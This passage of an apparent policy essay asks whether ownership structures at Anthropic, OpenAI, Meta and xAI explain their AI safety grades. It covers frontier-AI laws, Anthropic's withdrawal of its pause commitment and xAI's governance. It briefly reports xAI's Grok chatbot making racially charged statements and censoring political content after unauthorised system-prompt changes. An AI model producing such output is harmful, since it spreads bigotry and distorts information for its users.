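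Meta scored 10 out of 10 for listing the kinds of retaliation it forbids. Meanwhile, it was enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of global public policy who had written a critical memoir. An arbitrator barred her from promoting the book, and she faces a $50,000 fine for each breach. The Index's reviewers knew about the case and marked Meta down for it. But they could count only public cases, and there may be none at a company where staff are too frightened to speak.

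The reviewers also bring their own views. Sneha Revanur leads Encode, which OpenAI subpoenaed in 2025, and Stuart Russell signed the first Not For Private Gain letter against OpenAI's restructuring. The institute says it chose reviewers without conflicts of interest, and neither is known to have had money at stake. But the institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't check whether these two graded OpenAI more harshly than the other reviewers did.

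### When the law requires the document

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework, report on new frontier models and give staff an anonymous way to raise concerns, so all three demands are now at least partly law. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, and the European code contains much the same commitments.

This makes recent compliance much less informative. Suppose outsiders think a company is equally likely to be serious about safety or indifferent to it. If a serious company publishes a framework with probability *s* and an indifferent one with probability *i*, the chance that a company which has published is serious is

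*s* / (*s* + *i*)

Before the laws, the chance of publishing might have been 90% for a serious company (*s*) and 30% for an indifferent one (*i*). Publishing would then have raised the chance that a company was serious from 50% to 75%. If a legal duty raises *s* to 100% and *i* to 95%, publishing raises that chance only to about 51%. But failing to publish is now stronger evidence of indifference, because it risks a fine.

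xAI's newest framework, which took effect on 30 June 2026, is a good example. xAI (2026) promises to go ahead with a model only if it finds the risks acceptable, and makes no exception for what competitors do. On paper this is stricter than Anthropic's current policy. But the sentence closely follows the European code, which xAI cites repeatedly, and xAI itself decides what is acceptable. The section on governance is two sentences long. It commits the company to practices that meet "the requirements of applicable laws" and names nobody who can stop a release.

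Outside audits may soon lose their value as evidence in the same way. The Index's reviewers complained that almost no company had a truly independent review of its safety tests. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House task force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. If every company has an auditor in January, outsiders will learn little from that about which companies would have hired one by choice.

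Critics who wanted the documents may not mind a law that makes all four companies release them at once, regardless of who controls the votes. The law is a drawback only for people trying to measure how willing each company is to release documents voluntarily.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Publishing a framework is easier than following one. The companies have moved in the same direction on a much harder question, whether to stop building a model that isn't safe enough.

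Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks acceptable. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, describe this as a commitment to pause development if the measures weren't ready. Anthropic replaced that commitment on 24 February 2026, and now separates what it will do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It no longer promises to follow those industry-wide recommendations on its own.

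Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. First, its tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, for example, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results didn't prove that the risk was high. Second, American politics had turned against regulation. Third, some of the safeguards it would eventually need might be impossible for one company to build. It cited the research organisation RAND, which considers protection against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

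These reasons rest on the argument that if the most careful company stops while the others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace and the world may end up less safe. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) therefore makes the company's promises depend on its rivals. Anthropic will delay a highly capable model if it has a clear lead over everyone else, or if all its competitors at that level have strong safety measures that Anthropic has yet to match. Neither promise applies if some rivals are close behind and careless.

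The argument is reasonable for a single company but works badly if everyone adopts it. Two companies that each promise to pause if the other does can both keep their promises without ever pausing, because neither has promised to go first.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its word, and asks why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic can't keep. One of the Index's reviewers said the retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Anthropic told Business Insider that the change reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost.

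Anthropic has not restored the old promise, but some later revisions partly addressed the criticism. In April it added that it might consider pausing even where its rivals' behaviour did not require it to. Four weeks later it gave the Trust the power to approve outside reviewers of its risk reports and to request a review. In July it made a smaller change in the opposite direction by no longer sharing completely uncensored risk reports with nearly all staff, though at least 200 employees must still receive them. Nobody outside the company knows whether criticism caused the April changes, and Anthropic describes the pausing change as mostly a clarification.

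The February decision is a strong counterexample to the simple theory. Anthropic's founders had no special votes at the time, and the board is supposed to consult the Trust on changes to the policy. Anthropic still withdrew its most important safety promise and didn't restore it despite months of criticism.

OpenAI made a similar change under an even stronger ownership structure. In April 2025, when the nonprofit still controlled the whole business, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework to let it adjust its requirements if a competitor released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (Axios, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened their promises to pause. Competition explains these changes better than ownership does, since companies with a trust, a nonprofit and two sets of founders with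 supervoting shares all reached roughly the same position.

### Founders who gave way

xAI offers a counterexample in the other direction. In May 2025 its chatbot Grok began making racially charged statements, which xAI blamed on an unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions for how a chatbot should behave. It had given the same explanation for an episode of political censorship in February. After the May incident, xAI published Grok's system prompts and promised to keep them up to date.

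No law required xAI to publish its prompts, and it had no outside shareholders who could force Musk to do it. Public embarrassment seems to have been enough. Anthropic also publishes its prompts, but as of June 2026 OpenAI and Meta did not, so xAI was more open about its prompts under Musk's control than OpenAI was under a nonprofit's.

The concession took little effort, but xAI didn't keep it up very well. When the Index's staff checked in the spring of 2026, xAI hadn't updated the prompts since December.

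Meta has improved more steadily. It failed the first Index in 2024, then got a D in December 2025 and a D+ in July 2026, while Zuckerberg's control hardly changed. Reviewers credited it for a more detailed framework, bug bounties (rewards for people who find flaws) that cover catastrophic risks, and a change of attitude after it reshuffled its leadership. It also answered the institute's survey in 2026.

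Meta has promised to publish a specification of how its most advanced models should behave, including that they should accept being shut down. American law did not require this, and Meta refused to sign the European code, which asks for a similar document. Criticism is therefore a plausible cause of the promise, though Meta may also have wanted to match Anthropic and OpenAI, which already publish such specifications. By June 2026 Meta had not published its own.

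This doesn't prove that criticism alone moved Meta. The company was also fighting the New Mexico case and thousands of others over children's safety, so its lawyers had good reason to want it to look careful. But its response shows that an owner who can't lose a vote may still make changes.

### Four other explanations

Even if Anthropic and OpenAI do respond better overall, at least four things other than ownership could explain it.

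The first is what the leaders believe. Anthropic's founders talked about catastrophic risk long before they had a product, and would probably have published a safety framework under any share structure. Musk is harder to explain, because he has warned about AI for years and personally supported SB 1047, an earlier California safety bill, yet the Index's reviewers found xAI itself almost silent on policy. Either his beliefs affect xAI's conduct less than his statements suggest, or he doesn't think safety frameworks are much use.

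A company's customers may also affect how it answers safety criticism. Anthropic sells mostly to businesses, which may want to see safety documents before they sign a contract. The accounting firm KPMG, for example, is giving Claude to more than 276,000 employees and has its own reputation to protect. People who use Meta's chatbot inside WhatsApp pay nothing and are unlikely to ask for a safety framework.

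Some companies also depend more on staff who care about safety. In October 2025 a public statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it was safe. The Index found that six current Anthropic employees and four at OpenAI had signed it, and none at Meta or xAI. These numbers are tiny for companies of their size, but signing meant publicly opposing an employer's business plan, so many others may have agreed without signing. If a company expects its researchers to resign over a broken promise, it has a reason to keep that promise regardless of who elects its board.

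The last is legal exposure, because the companies face different plaintiffs and regulators, and their documents may reflect what their lawyers fear. In October 2026 eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI over harm to minors, borrowing their approach from New Mexico's case against Meta (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*). If OpenAI becomes more careful with teenagers next year, the lawsuit will be a more obvious cause than its nonprofit.

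Four companies are too few to separate the effect of ownership on their grades from the effects of beliefs, customers, staff and legal exposure. If a grade depends on a baseline plus a separate effect for each of these five causes, there are six unknown numbers and only four grades to estimate them from. Infinitely many combinations of effects would fit those grades perfectly, including some in which ownership has a large effect and some in which it has none.

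Comparing more companies would help only somewhat, because a company's ownership structure isn't independent of its people's beliefs about AI. Anthropic's founders created the Trust because they worried about AI, and that worry could explain both the Trust and the good grades. People who worry about AI then choose to work there partly because of the Trust. Studies of share structures in other industries have the same problem.

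### xAI before and after the listing

The effect of ownership is somewhat easier to isolate by following one company as its ownership changes. Musk ran xAI both when it was private and after it became part of a listed group, with much the same beliefs and many of the same customers.

| Date | Ownership | What xAI did |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Private | Missed its deadline for a safety framework, but published Grok's prompts |
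| July–August 2025 | Private | Released Grok 4 without a safety report, then published the report and the framework |
| Late 2025 | Private | Answered the Index's survey and got a D |
| February 2026 | Became part of SpaceX | |
| April–June 2026 | Part of SpaceX, not yet listed | Did not answer the survey, for the first time |
| 12 June 2026 | SpaceX listed its shares | |
| 30 June 2026 | Part of a listed company | Put a new framework into effect |

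xAI's new framework took effect only 18 days after the listing, but this is weak evidence that outside shareholders made the company more responsive. xAI must have started writing the framework before the listing, and it was preparing for European rules that would have applied to a private company too. The framework also names no one with authority over releases, a gap the Index's reviewers also found in xAI's earlier policies.

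xAI's silence on the survey is more informative because no law required an answer. It had answered when it was private and vulnerable, and stopped once it belonged to a much larger company that could pay its losses. This fits the idea that joining SpaceX protected xAI from critics before the listing had any chance to expose it to them. There are duller possibilities, such as lawyers telling everyone to say as little as possible before a sale of shares, or the person who used to fill in the survey having left.

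xAI's fall from a D to an F is weaker evidence than its silence, because the July edition added indicators on safety incidents and military use. Reviewers also cited the Grok images when they gave xAI a failing grade for harm to the public, and that scandal happened while xAI was still private.

Comparing xAI with Meta over the same months is a little more informative. Both companies had a D in December 2025, both had founders who could not lose a vote, and both faced the new Californian law. *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025) had also put both among the worst performers on existential safety. By July, Meta had risen to fourth of nine companies and xAI had fallen to seventh. Neither founder control nor the law can explain why Meta rose and xAI fell.

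Musk had control throughout, so this comparison tests the effect of joining SpaceX and selling shares to the public, not the effect of founder control. Anthropic may offer a better test of founder control, because its founders gained their guaranteed majority only after it had dropped the promise to pause. If it revises the policy again, critics can compare its response to them with its response in February. But Anthropic gained public shareholders at the same time as its founders gained their majority, so it will still be hard to tell which change caused any difference.
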